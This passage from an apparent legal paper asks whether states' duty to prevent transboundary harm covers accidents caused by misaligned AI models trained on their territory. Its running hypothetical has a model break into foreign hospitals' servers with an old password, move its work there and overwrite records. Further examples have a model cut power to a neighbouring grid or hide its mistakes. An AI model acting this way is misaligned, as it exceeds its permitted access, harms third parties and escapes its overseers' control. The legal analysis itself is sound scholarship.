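On the better reading, the developer's home country is also a state of origin. It has jurisdiction because international law generally lets a state regulate its own companies' conduct abroad. The word "planned" may also support this reading, since it fits a company whose engineers design a training run in one country and start it remotely in another. However, the text that the International Law Commission (1998) provisionally adopted mentioned only activities "carried out" in a state. The Commission added planning later, probably because a duty of prevention has to start before the activity does, rather than to bring in a second state.

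The rule that the territorial claim prevails is needed only when two governments' claims conflict. Two governments that each require a safety test are not in conflict, so the rule does not support an objection from the home country. The International Law Commission also expected jurisdictions to overlap, and wrote that states in that position must comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly.

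Using a model is a separate activity from training it. If a shipping firm in a third country connects the model to its port's control system, and the model damages ships in a neighbouring port, the firm's country is the state of origin for that use. The country where the training took place would argue that the firm created the risk by connecting the model. That argument is strong if the firm removed safeguards or ignored instructions, but weak if the damage resulted from behaviour that the model learned in training and that the firm could not have detected.

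Some developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Publication is an activity in the developer's country, and it is that government's last chance to exercise any control. After that, each copy runs on the territory of whichever state its user is in. A country with no AI industry can become a state of origin because one resident has rented servers. The same is true if thieves copy a private model, except that the developer's government could then be asked why the model was so easy to steal.

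In the overnight accident, the model moved its own work onto the hospitals' servers, so part of the activity took place in the affected state. It still makes more sense to treat the intrusion as a consequence of what the company was doing at home, just as the sulphur that reached Washington State was a consequence of smelting across the border at Trail. A government might argue that the affected state was also a state of origin and that the harm was therefore partly domestic, but the hospitals neither planned nor ran any of the activity.

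### What counts as a risk

Under the International Law Commission's objective definition, an activity carries a risk if a properly informed observer saw, or ought to have seen, that it might cause harm. This applies even if the people in charge underestimated the danger or knew nothing about it. An accident does not show that there was a risk if no informed observer could have recognised one at the time.

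The 1996 working group's draft also included, in square brackets, activities that carried no recognisable risk but still caused significant harm. Members disagreed about whether any of the rules should apply to such activities, and asked governments for their views. The final articles leave them out, so the 2001 text does not cover a wholly unforeseeable AI accident. Misalignment in general is foreseeable, but it is harder to determine what a state should have known about a particular model, and that question falls under the standard of care.

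The articles apply to an activity for as long as it goes on, so one that was safe at the start can come within them later. The Commission's example is a perfectly safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. New scientific knowledge can have the same effect if it reveals a weakness in a structure or its materials. Running an AI model can likewise become a risky activity even though its weights haven't changed, for example if a developer gives it internet access for the first time, or if researchers discover that the method used to train it teaches models to hide their mistakes.

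In *'Handle with Care'*, a chapter on what due diligence requires of states that develop or use AI, Coco and Dias (2024) infer from the passage about scientific knowledge that the mere existence of a risk can trigger the no-harm rule. They contrast this with the *Corfu Channel* principle, which requires that the state knew, or should have known, of the harmful acts. The contrast is real but smaller than they suggest, because under the Commission's definition a danger that no informed observer could recognise is not a risk.

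### How much risk is enough

The International Law Commission considers harm "significant" if it is more than detectable, but it need not be serious or substantial. The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something such as health, industry, property, farming or the environment, and people must be able to measure that effect by objective standards. What counts as significant also changes over time, as people come to value things they once thought unimportant. Losing a computer file might have been a clerical nuisance when hospitals kept their appointments in paper diaries, but a hospital group that loses its appointment system today may have to cancel operations, and it can count how many.

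The Commission asked whether the probability and severity of harm together reach a significant level, rather than setting a separate threshold for each. It borrowed this test from a 1990 European code on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes. Article 2 names a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm as two kinds of risk that qualify. Ultrahazardous activities, where harm is rare but would be grave, normally involve the second kind. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, adopted the same two kinds of risk for harm to the environment beyond national borders, and added long-term effects.

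Some invented figures show how the test might work. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to 10 million deaths in other countries. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 1,000 deaths. Now suppose a chemical plant near a border has a 50 per cent chance of an accident that would kill 20 people on the other side. Its expected loss is 10 deaths, and nobody would doubt that the articles cover it. The training run would almost certainly harm no one, but by this measure it is a hundred times worse than the plant.

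The Commission, however, gives no such formula and no number at which the duty begins. Expected loss is only one reading of "combined effect". A government might give extra weight to disasters from which a country could never recover, which would make the training run look worse still. Or it might disregard any chance below some minimum, reasoning that the Commission did not want its rules to cover virtually every activity. Expected loss already gives little weight to very small chances, since a 1 in 10 billion chance of the same disaster comes to a thousandth of a death. The greater difficulty is estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Scientists can use past accidents to estimate how often chemical plants explode, but they have no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

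The overnight accident is harder to fit into this test than the catastrophe, because the Commission excluded activities with a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. The job that led to the break-in looks very much like such an activity, since the break-in might not recur in a thousand repetitions and its harm is the loss of some hospitals' appointment records.

The affected state should reply that the relevant activity is the company's whole programme of training and testing, not one night's work. If each job had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a break-in abroad, and the company ran 200,000 jobs a year, the chance of at least one break-in that year would be about 86 per cent. This approach seems right, because regulators judge a factory by its years of operation rather than by a single shift. The 2025 climate opinion also gives it some support. According to the University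 of Auckland's summary, even an activity that is "insignificant in isolation" can give rise to the duty of prevention. The Court was adding up the emissions of many states over many years, and adding up one company's jobs is a much smaller step.

### Why the consequences have to be physical

The International Law Commission required "physical consequences" to keep the subject manageable. It wanted to exclude harm that states do to each other through monetary, social and economic policy. If a central bank raises interest rates and people in a neighbouring country lose their jobs, these articles don't cover the harm, though the neighbour may have good reason to complain. Under paragraph 16 of the commentary on Article 1, the activity must have physical consequences across the border, and those consequences must cause significant harm.

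Paragraph 17 makes the test stricter by requiring the consequence to arise "out of the very nature of the activity". This means that the activity must have a physical quality and the consequences must flow from that quality. The Commission gives the example of a stockpile of weapons. Keeping weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in a war, so a neighbour's fear of attack is not covered. But the explosives and incendiaries might go off by accident, and that risk is inherent in storing them.

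Frontier training has some ordinary physical consequences. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* examines 247 AI data-centre projects announced between 2018 and 2025 and tries to measure their effects across borders, mainly carbon emissions and pressure on water supplies. Such harm poses no special problem for the articles, since smoke from a data centre's generators is much like smoke from a smelter. However, these physical effects did not destroy the hospitals' records.

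### An explosion or a decision to fire?

Using the stockpile example, a lawyer could compare a misaligned AI system that does damage abroad either to a shell that explodes in storage or to the decision to fire one.

This case resembles the explosion in that nobody chose the result. Training had left the model with a tendency to get around obstacles by whatever means worked, and the tendency lay dormant, like the explosive in a shell, until a slow machine and an old password set it off. The example probably leaves out war because a government that attacks its neighbour has made a choice, and other rules of international law deal with that choice. A misaligned system may cause harm without anyone making such a choice, so comparing it to war instead of the explosion would leave the victims with very little legal recourse.

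On the other side, the model searched for faster machines and found a way into them, which makes it more like a soldier than an exploding shell, which doesn't look for a target. The requirement of a physical quality is an even more serious obstacle. An explosive kills people through its chemistry, whereas a dangerous model is dangerous because of the information in it. Two data centres may have identical machines and use the same amount of electricity, while one trains a harmless model and the other trains a model that breaks into hospitals.

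Information is physical in the sense that computers store it as electrical charges and send it through cables, but a defender of the explosion analogy can't rely on this. If a signal were enough, the Commission's limit would exclude almost nothing. Banks also move money by sending signals through cables, so the limit would not exclude even the monetary policies it was meant to exclude.

The drafting history gives the affected state some support. From 1996 until the draft of June 2001, the commentary also required the consequence to arise "in response to a natural law" and to flow from the activity's physical quality, "not from an intervening policy decision". Both phrases are absent from the final commentaries, which the International Law Commission adopted between 30 July and 3 August 2001. The final text does not explain why.

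The deletions are weak evidence that the Commission abandoned the idea that an intervening decision breaks the physical link, though the hospitals' government could argue that it did. The drafters may simply have thought the phrases unnecessary, and they kept the stockpile example, which makes much the same distinction. The phrase about policy decisions would have helped the company's government little anyway, since a program that looks for a faster machine is not making policy. "Natural law" would have given it a stronger argument against covering software, because gunpowder burns according to chemistry, and describing a search for passwords in the same way is at least strained. Removing the phrase removes that argument, but the requirement of a physical quality remains.

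A misaligned system is therefore closer to the explosion on the question of who decided. Whether its consequences are physical is a separate question, and the answer may depend on what the system damages.

### A power grid, stolen data and lost money

Suppose a misaligned model switches off part of a neighbouring country's power grid while pursuing some task of its own. Transformers burn out, and patients on ventilators die. These consequences are plainly physical, and they cause measurable harm to people and property, as paragraph 16 requires. The state of origin would rely on paragraph 17 and point out that the dangerous physical quality belonged to the grid, which is in the affected state, and that its own territory had contributed only a computer program. If software opened a dam's gates by mistake and flooded the country downstream, the articles would clearly apply, but in that case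 the water would have come from the state of origin.

A court could accept that argument, but it would have to decide that an activity that foreseeably burns out transformers abroad has no physical consequences there. It seems more natural to read paragraph 17 in light of its stated aim of excluding the effects of economic and similar policies. Damage to the grid is therefore the affected state's best case under the 2001 articles, though it could still fail.

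The hospitals' case is weaker. Overwriting a record alters magnetic marks or electrical charges on a disk, but the disk still works, and the hospitals have lost information. If patients then miss their treatment and become seriously ill, they suffer bodily harm. But this sequence does not fit paragraph 16, in which physical consequences produce the harm, because here the loss of information comes first and the physical harm results from it. A generous court might overlook this where lives were at stake. If the model had copied the records instead, the hospitals would still have all their data and no patient would have missed an appointment. The injury would be to privacy, and it is very hard to identify a physical consequence in that.

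The duty may cover a financial loss that follows from a physical event, but not one that doesn't. If a misaligned trading program causes a crash on a foreign stock exchange, investors may lose billions without anything physical having happened. The Commission's wording excludes that loss, even though a company's faulty program is not a state policy and so falls outside the Commission's exclusion of economic policy. If a factory loses the same amount because a misaligned model has cut off its electricity, the loss could qualify, since it has a physical cause and the commentary lists industry among the things that significant harm may affect.

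### Coco and Dias on a wider customary rule

Coco and Dias avoid most of these difficulties by arguing that the 2001 articles are narrower than customary international law. In their view, the Commission limited its text to physical effects for practical purposes, and the customary no-harm rule extends to at least some non-physical harm. They conclude that a state may be liable if someone on its territory uses AI to intercept or extract private data in another country, or to spread disinformation there. If they are right, the duty might cover the copied hospital records.

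They support this partly with history, pointing out that the rule arose from disputes about matters such as weapons and hostile propaganda, well before the environment became an international concern. They also quote Quentin-Baxter, the first special rapporteur, who wrote in 1983 that there had never been any intention to reduce the topic to ecological questions "or to any other subcategory of activities involving the physical uses of territory". The remark is good evidence that the rule was not only about the environment. But it also suggests that the rule was limited to physical activities, since Quentin-Baxter took it for granted that the topic was the physical uses of territory.

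Their evidence from state practice consists of three kinds of loss, taken from surveys by the United Nations Secretariat: revenue a state loses when a boundary is drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating a population. They trace the survey's point about lost revenue to one judge's separate opinion in a 1969 case about the North Sea. The anxiety is not a physical harm, but it arose from the danger of a nuclear accident, which is a physical hazard. It therefore shows that states may recognise non-physical losses from a physical hazard, but not that they accept a duty where the hazard itself is only information.

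Two treaties that Coco and Dias mention come closer to what they need. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union requires members to prevent electrical equipment from disrupting telecommunications in other member states. A 1936 convention on broadcasting requires its parties to make sure transmissions from their territory do not incite war or damage international understanding through incorrect statements. The harm in the second treaty comes entirely from what listeners hear. But both are treaties, not custom, and an opponent could argue that governments wrote the rules down because custom did not already contain them.

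Their examples also omit a misaligned AI system that copies another country's data when nobody wanted it to. The data thefts and disinformation campaigns they describe are deliberate uses of AI. The example closest to an accident is the testing of AI-powered robots, but the harm from a runaway robot is plainly physical. A state harmed by unwanted copying would have to look for support in what governments have said and done about computer intrusions, where, as UNIDIR notes, even the threshold of harm remains unsettled.

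## Whether the duty binds states outside environmental law

Nearly every court decision that confirms the duty of prevention concerns pollution, rivers or the climate. To invoke the duty over AI, a government therefore has to show that the duty was never limited to the environment, or that states have since accepted it for digital technology. Computer intrusions are the best available test case because governments have argued about them at the United Nations for decades, and because the overnight accident was itself an intrusion. Human rights law offers a separate argument, which starts from the right to life.

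### A voluntary norm for computer intrusions

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving information and communications technologies. Much of the argument depends on that sentence. In 2021 a later group, with experts from 25 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, explained what it meant. If a state knows that such an act is coming from or passing through its territory, or has received notice of it in good faith, it should take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and deal with it. As UNIDIR points out, the state doesn't have to monitor everything on its networks.

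The experts called this a voluntary, non-binding norm and kept it out of their chapter on international law. Kenny (2023), a critic of attempts to find a binding duty here, writes that a second UN group, open to every state, discussed due diligence at length in 2021 but could not agree on any wording. The subject went into the chair's summary of points too controversial for the main text.

The norm would do little for the hospitals even if it were binding. An internationally wrongful act is a breach of international law, and private companies have few obligations under international law to breach. The 2021 experts wrote of private actors committing such acts, which may stretch the term to cover criminal gangs, but it probably does not cover a program that nobody told to break in. The norm also applies only when a state knows about the act. The government in the example knew nothing until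 morning, and under the norm it should then have investigated and stopped whatever was still going on.

### Which governments call the duty binding

France, the Netherlands and Romania are among the states that treat due diligence in cyberspace as law, and Kenny notes that most of the others are European too. Romania holds an especially broad version, under which a state may be responsible for the effects of private persons' conduct if it failed to take the necessary measures to prevent them. Read literally, that would cover a company training an AI model.

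Argentina, by contrast, says "there is no obligation of due diligence when it comes to cybersecurity". The United States says it has not found evidence to support a general obligation. The United Kingdom says that states' description of the norm as non-binding indicates that their practice has not yet made it law. Israel warns against importing rules that developed in a different setting. New Zealand is "not yet convinced", and thinks that any such duty should apply only if the state actually knew of the activity, not if it only had reason to know. Requiring actual knowledge would defeat many claims about AI, for the same reasons that the *Corfu Channel* duty is hard to apply to training runs.

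These statements matter because custom needs both a general practice and *opinio juris*, states' belief that the law requires it. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the International Court of Justice required the practice to be extensive and virtually uniform, and to include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. Kenny finds too little of either. National computer emergency teams exchange information and help each other with incidents, but Israel describes this as voluntary cooperation. Kenny knows of no state that has acted against an attack from its territory because it thought the law required it to.

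Kenny also points out that several governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, openly run operations in foreign networks. France and the Netherlands do so too, although they endorse the duty. These operations are fairly weak evidence against the duty, because it concerns what a government lets other people do from its territory. A government can spy abroad while accepting that it must stop criminals at home. A much stronger objection is that the states with the most advanced cyber capabilities, which the duty would affect most, do not recognise it. With AI, the specially affected states would include the few where companies train frontier models.

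The disagreement continued in a later, five-year round of UN talks. Digital Watch reports that the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft text included so little of the discussion on due diligence.

### Coco and Dias's patchwork

In a 2021 article that Kenny quotes at length, Coco and Dias argue that nobody needs to prove a special rule for cyberspace, because states already have "a patchwork of duties to prevent, stop and redress harm". The patchwork includes the *Corfu Channel* principle, the duty to prevent transboundary harm, duties to protect human rights within the state's jurisdiction and, in an armed conflict, the duty to ensure respect for the laws of war. In their view, all of these duties apply to computers unless states have agreed a special rule to the contrary.

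Applying old law to new technology in this way has good precedent. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the laws of war governed nuclear weapons, although much of that law was older than the weapons. It did not require proof of a separate custom for them. Governments have also agreed repeatedly at the United Nations that international law applies to cyber operations.

Kenny replies that the duty to prevent transboundary harm developed as a rule of environmental law and does not automatically extend to other fields. On this view, a state might have to stop someone from using a computer to open the valves of a foreign chemical plant, because that would cause pollution, but it would have no such duty to prevent data theft. Kenny relies on the Court's 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, in which the judges said that duties to prevent differ from one treaty to another and declined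 to set a general rule. Kenny also reads *Corfu Channel* narrowly, as a case about the right of British ships to pass peacefully through Albania's coastal waters.

Kenny also argues that a general duty would have absurd results. Governments would already be bound to prevent human rights abuses by their companies and bank failures that spread abroad, so it is hard to see why they have spent years negotiating over such things. But the same reasoning would count against the customary duty to prevent pollution. States concluded many treaties on pollution even though custom already required them to prevent it, because a general duty of care leaves most of the details open.

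A norm can be labeled voluntary and still reflect a binding duty. The same list of voluntary norms asks states to respect human rights online, which human rights law already requires. The 2021 experts wrote that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other". The label is much stronger evidence against a binding duty when a government says, as Israel did, that the sentence belongs among the voluntary norms because it is not yet law.

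Kenny's narrow reading of *Corfu Channel* is hard to reconcile with the judgment. The judges stated the duty not to allow harmful use of territory in general terms, separately from the freedom of shipping. But the duty they stated protects only the *rights* of other states. In the hospitals' case, the right most obviously at issue is the affected state's sovereignty, and governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that an intrusion into a computer can break.

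The affected state's case therefore depends heavily on which country is the state of origin. If the company had trained its model in France or the Netherlands, the affected state could hold that government to its own published position on cyberspace. If the company had trained it in the United States or the United Kingdom, the affected state would have to persuade judges that a general duty already bound that country. The US or UK government might also claim an exemption as a persistent objector, a state that openly and consistently opposed a customary rule while the rule was forming.

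### A comparison with solar geoengineering

Coco and Dias's argument works better for solar geoengineering, which also has no comprehensive treaty of its own. Solar geoengineering would cool the earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, but it might also change the rainfall in countries that never agreed to it. The nearest treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention, is a purpose-based ban. In force since 1978, it prohibits military or other hostile use of techniques that alter natural processes, but doesn't restrict peaceful use. A government that sprayed particles to save its own harvests would not violate it, even if the monsoon failed in a neighboring country as a result.

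The duty of prevention fills that gap without any custom specific to geoengineering. In 2021 the International Law Commission adopted guidelines on protecting the atmosphere that call for prudence and caution in any deliberate large-scale modification of it, subject to existing rules of international law. Lawyers can apply those rules fairly easily because the particles are physical and the harm is environmental. The obstacle to applying the duty to AI is therefore the kind of harm, not the lack of a treaty or the technology's novelty. A state whose hospital records were overwritten cannot rely on the comparison with geoengineering, because its harm is not environmental.

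### The International Law Commission's new topic

The International Law Commission is now studying due diligence across the whole of international law. Penelope Ridings proposed the topic in *La diligence due en droit international* (2024), which traces due diligence to the idea that states must prevent the use of their territory for activities that harm the rights and interests of other states. That description is not limited to the environment. The Commission took up the topic in 2025 and made Ridings special rapporteur, according to its official guide, *Due diligence in international law*. The General Assembly took note of the decision on 15 December 2025.

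The climate opinion of July 2025 treated due diligence as a standard attached to other duties. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to the Council of Europe's legal advisers that September, Ridings (2025) argued that the opinion had not settled the question, and that some state practice also treats due diligence as a duty in its own right, in the form the *Corfu Channel* judges gave it. Her main modern example was governments' statements on cyberspace. She also asked which rights of other states would trigger such a duty, a question the hospitals' government would have to answer.

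In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, a lecture given the following February, Ridings (2026) pointed out that the Court had placed the environmental duty within the broader no-harm principle of *Corfu Channel*. She asked whether this could support a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, which the Court had not expressly recognized. If the Commission recognizes such a duty, that would probably help claims about AI more than anything in the 2001 articles, because the duty need not depend on physical consequences.

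Her introductory first report (A/CN.4/792, 4 March 2026) surveys material from the late nineteenth century onwards and sets out questions for later reports. UNIDIR says she plans to look for elements of due diligence that apply both generally and in special fields, possibly including information technology.

The Commission debated the report in July. On 6 July Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, proposed a way to separate three ideas that courts and governments often run together:

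- The **no-harm rule** is the broad foundation, an obligation not to allow harmful activities within the state's jurisdiction or control.
- The **prevention principle** is the elaboration of that rule in environmental law, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement of environmental impact assessment.
- **Due diligence** is the standard of conduct for judging whether a state has complied with the prevention principle.

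On this view, a state harmed by AI could invoke the no-harm rule, which would not be confined to the environment. But the threshold and the requirement of an assessment would belong to environmental law, and Oyarzábal's wording leaves open what standard of care goes with the no-harm rule in other fields. Someone would have to work out all three again for software. Oyarzábal also describes prevention more narrowly than the 2001 articles, which are not confined to the environment.

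Oyarzábal is cautious about borrowing from environmental law. Its version of due diligence might fit other fields badly, though it is a tempting template because courts and governments have developed due diligence in most detail there. A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already tried to compare the fields, but Oyarzábal says it ended because it lacked a workable method.

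One of Oyarzábal's other suggestions would help with AI. He wants the Commission to examine what a state "ought to have known", and argues that the more technologically capable a state is, the more others can expect it to know. A country with leading AI companies and government experts who test their models would then have less excuse for ignorance than one that only hosts a data centre.

Neither Oyarzábal in the July debate nor Ridings in her talk to the Council of Europe mentioned AI, and it does not appear in the Commission's outline of Ridings's first report. Governments can raise it themselves when they comment on the Commission's work each autumn in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. Their comments count differently from Commission members' speeches, because members serve as individual experts and customary law depends on what states accept as law.

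### Precaution as a general principle

Druzin and colleagues avoid the dispute over pollution cases by arguing that two rules together already require states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. Under the precautionary principle, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. The right to life obliges them to protect people from threats to their lives.

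Druzin and colleagues treat precaution as a general principle of international law. General principles are a source of law alongside treaties and custom, and a lawyer can try to establish one without the same proof of state practice that custom requires. Kenny reports fears among governments and members of the International Law Commission that principles of this kind could therefore become a "custom-lite".

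The evidence that precaution applies beyond the environment is respectable but mixed. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology use it to protect health. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety lets members take provisional measures when the science is insufficient, and European Union courts apply precaution to public health and consumer safety. But in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the principle had not yet been authoritatively formulated outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel knew of no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised it as a general principle or as custom. Druzin and colleagues cite these rulings fairly in their footnotes.

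Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires a state to act or only justifies it in acting. If it only justifies action, a government that restricts AI can use it as a defence when a trading partner complains, but a government that does nothing breaks no rule. Druzin and colleagues prefer to read it as a requirement and cite a 2011 opinion from the law of the sea tribunal, whose judges made precaution part of the care that a state already owed. That opinion supports using precaution as a guide to carrying out an existing duty, but it doesn't show that precaution creates a new one.

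Kenny's main objection to cyber due diligence is that careful conduct must attach to some established rule. The right to life can supply that rule, so the objection has no force here. The right appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in regional treaties, and Druzin and colleagues also regard it as custom. The argument therefore requires only that the right to life be read to cover uncertain dangers, not that precaution be a general principle.

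### What the right to life requires

Human rights treaties do not directly bind companies, but they require governments to protect people from threats that others create. This duty suits misalignment unusually well because it applies whether or not a human is behind the threat. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to a natural disaster, and the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has applied it to diseases and pollution. By the same reasoning, it would cover a model that endangers lives while pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

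The Human Rights Committee wrote in *General Comment 36*, its guidance on the right to life, that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" and can violate the right even if no one dies. The European Court expects states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. Druzin and colleagues would apply the same framework to AI but leave the choice of rules to each government. Even if they are right, a state could therefore comply by supervising frontier training without banning any of it.

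The argument about extinction is weakest on uncertainty. The European cases show that a state must act before a known kind of accident happens, but not that it must act when experts disagree about whether the danger exists. In the waste-site case, a methane explosion killed 39 people at a rubbish dump in Istanbul in 1993, two years after an expert report had warned of that danger.

Druzin and colleagues also cite a complaint against Australia by people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, in which the Human Rights Committee considered the effects of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The islanders won on other rights but lost on the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government accused of failing to prevent an AI catastrophe could make the same argument if the catastrophe may be many years away, though it would have to show that it was using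 the time to protect people.

Opponents of early regulation, such as the legal scholar John McGinnis, would wait until regulators know more, because they consider AI's benefits certain and the existential danger speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good policy argument, but it doesn't show what human rights law requires. The law probably supports a more modest duty. Given the fears of many AI researchers, it would be hard for a government to defend not investigating the danger at all, but it is much less clear that those fears oblige it to stop a particular training run.

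### Whether a state owes human rights duties to people abroad

Druzin and colleagues base their argument about harm to people in other countries mainly on a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The judges wrote that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the damage results from activities that began inside it. Druzin and colleagues think this "clearly" extends to AI. However, the opinion was about the environment and came from a regional court.

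The European Court of Human Rights has been far more restrictive. In April 2024 it rejected the claims of six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries over greenhouse gas emissions, holding that those countries did not owe them human rights duties merely because emissions had harmed them in Portugal. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, takes a broader view. It expects states to control activities, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. But the United States has long denied that the covenant protects people outside its territory, and China has signed but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues see the existing human rights courts and committees as a practical advantage of their approach, but that advantage is small for the United States and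 China, which have the leading AI companies.

An extinction claim can avoid this problem. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the residents of the state where the training takes place, and that state certainly has a duty to protect their lives. A resident could therefore demand the same precautions that a foreign government would want, without mentioning anyone abroad.

The hospitals' patients cannot do this, because all the victims of the overnight accident live in the affected state. They would also have to show a threat to life, and most lost appointments do not threaten life. The right to life is therefore most useful against the largest and least certain danger, and does little for victims of the smaller accidents that a misaligned system seems more likely to cause.

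### The UN human rights office on AI agents

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has since applied due diligence directly to AI in a report published on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. García Salamanca summarizes the report in detail in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*. The High Commissioner traces the duty to *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* but takes the most demanding form of the duty from a 2025 Inter-American Court opinion on the climate emergency, which calls for thorough risk assessment based on the best available science.

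Part of the analysis concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and may interact with one another. They are harder to explain and predict, and the High Commissioner argues that this increases a government's responsibility rather than giving it an excuse. Researchers have documented many of the risks, so states know of them or ought to know. This test is much stricter than the one New Zealand would accept for cyber operations. It would cover the overnight accident, because the company's government could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told it about that night's job.

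The duty covers the design and development of AI as well as its use, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, so it can apply during training. The High Commissioner wants states not to deploy systems in areas such as policing, border control and military use if they cannot adequately reduce the risks. García Salamanca thinks this effectively makes states prove that a system is safe. In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden of proof in that way.

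García Salamanca's summary lists biased algorithms, discriminatory results and automated errors as examples of documented risk. A government could deal with all of these and still do nothing about models that break into foreign computers. García Salamanca notes that the High Commissioner proposes no binding way to enforce the duties against an unwilling state. The High Commissioner is a UN official, whose interpretation may persuade governments but cannot create customary international law for them.

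Governments have acknowledged that AI may be dangerous. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, who told the General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is a statement of policy, and Britain can hold it while maintaining that due diligence in cyberspace is not yet binding law. Evidence of a customary duty for AI would be, for example, a government explaining that it supervises its AI companies because it owes this to other states, or demanding such supervision from another government as a matter of right.

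## How much care a state owes when the danger is uncertain

If the duty of prevention applies to AI, the state of origin must decide how much to do about a danger that nobody can measure well. Article 3 of the 2001 articles requires it to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The International Law Commission deliberately put prevention first. A state may settle for minimising the risk only if it cannot fully prevent the harm, and even then it must aim to reduce the possibility of harm "to the lowest point".

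This is still a standard of due diligence, though it sounds like a guarantee of safety. In the overnight accident, the affected state would have to show what the government of the company's country failed to do.

### What a good government does

The Commission expects the care of "a good Government". Such a government has laws on dangerous activities and enough money and staff to monitor them. It makes reasonable efforts to learn the relevant facts, adopts timely policies to deal with them, and enforces those policies. It can leave the activity itself to a private company, in which case it must set and apply the rules, and the Commission expects the company to pay for prevention. A government would therefore need rules on what an AI developer must do before it gives a model access to other people's computers, and somebody competent to check that the developer has done it. It would not need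 an official to approve every job the developer runs overnight.

The Commission's closest example to the overnight accident is a fire in November 1986 at a warehouse near Basel owned by the chemical company Sandoz. Water from the fire hoses carried pesticides into the Rhine and on to Germany. Nobody had intended the pollution, and the company was private, but the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence because it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately. The case is a weak precedent, since no court ruled on it and the Commission relies largely on newspaper reports, but the government did accept that it could fail in its duty through poor regulation alone.

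A state owes more care when an activity is more dangerous, and ultrahazardous activities need much stricter policies and much more vigorous enforcement. The Commission also lists the size of the operation, its location, special climate conditions and the materials used as factors. Location and climate matter little for software, since a model can reach a server on another continent as easily as one nearby. Size is more useful, and a model's skills could be treated like the materials. A government should watch a model that can break into well-defended networks more closely than one that only translates text.

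States with greater capacity also owe more care. The Commission accepts that the care expected of a country with a developed economy and elaborate institutions differs from that expected of a poorer one, but it expects every government to be vigilant and to monitor hazardous activities on its territory. The standard also rises over time, because governments have to keep up with technology and science, and a procedure that was once reasonable may stop being so.

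### The *Alabama* and the excuse of weak law

A government that failed to supervise a company cannot excuse itself by saying that it was willing but its law gave it no power to do so. An arbitration over a warship rejected that excuse in 1872.

During the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool built a steamer for the breakaway southern states. Britain was neutral, and American diplomats warned it about the ship's purpose. British officials acted too slowly, and the ship sailed in July 1862. It took on guns abroad and, as the *Alabama*, captured or sank more than 60 merchant ships. After the war the United States claimed compensation, and the two countries submitted the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva.

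All five arbitrators found that Britain had failed to use due diligence over the *Alabama*, although one gave separate reasons. *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* also criticises Britain for later admitting the ship freely to colonial ports instead of acting against it. According to the law professor William Park, the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold, worth nearly $330 million today, for its part in building, fitting out and servicing Confederate ships.

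The two governments disagreed about what due diligence meant. Britain defined it as the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States defined it as diligence in proportion to the importance of the matter and the strength of the state exercising it. The International Law Commission thinks the American definition largely persuaded the arbitrators. The arbitrators also rejected Britain's plea that it had lacked the legal means to act, because a neutral state was obliged to amend insufficient laws.

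On this reasoning, a government with no power to inspect an AI laboratory could not excuse itself by pointing to that gap in its own law. It also could not excuse itself by showing that other governments do no more, since that would apply the British definition. This matters a good deal for frontier training, where ordinary government practice is recent and limited.

The award has weaknesses as a precedent for AI. The official print in The Gazette records that the arbitrators had to apply three rules set out in a treaty between the two countries. Britain had accepted those rules for the arbitration but denied that they were law in 1862. The danger was also fairly certain. British officials had evidence about a specific ship built for one side in an ongoing war, whereas a government supervising AI may have no particular reason to suspect the model that eventually causes harm.

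### Seabed mining and plausible risks

A company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) advised on what a sponsoring state owes. No company had yet mined the deep seabed commercially, and scientists knew little about what mining would do to life there. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) calls due diligence "a variable concept".

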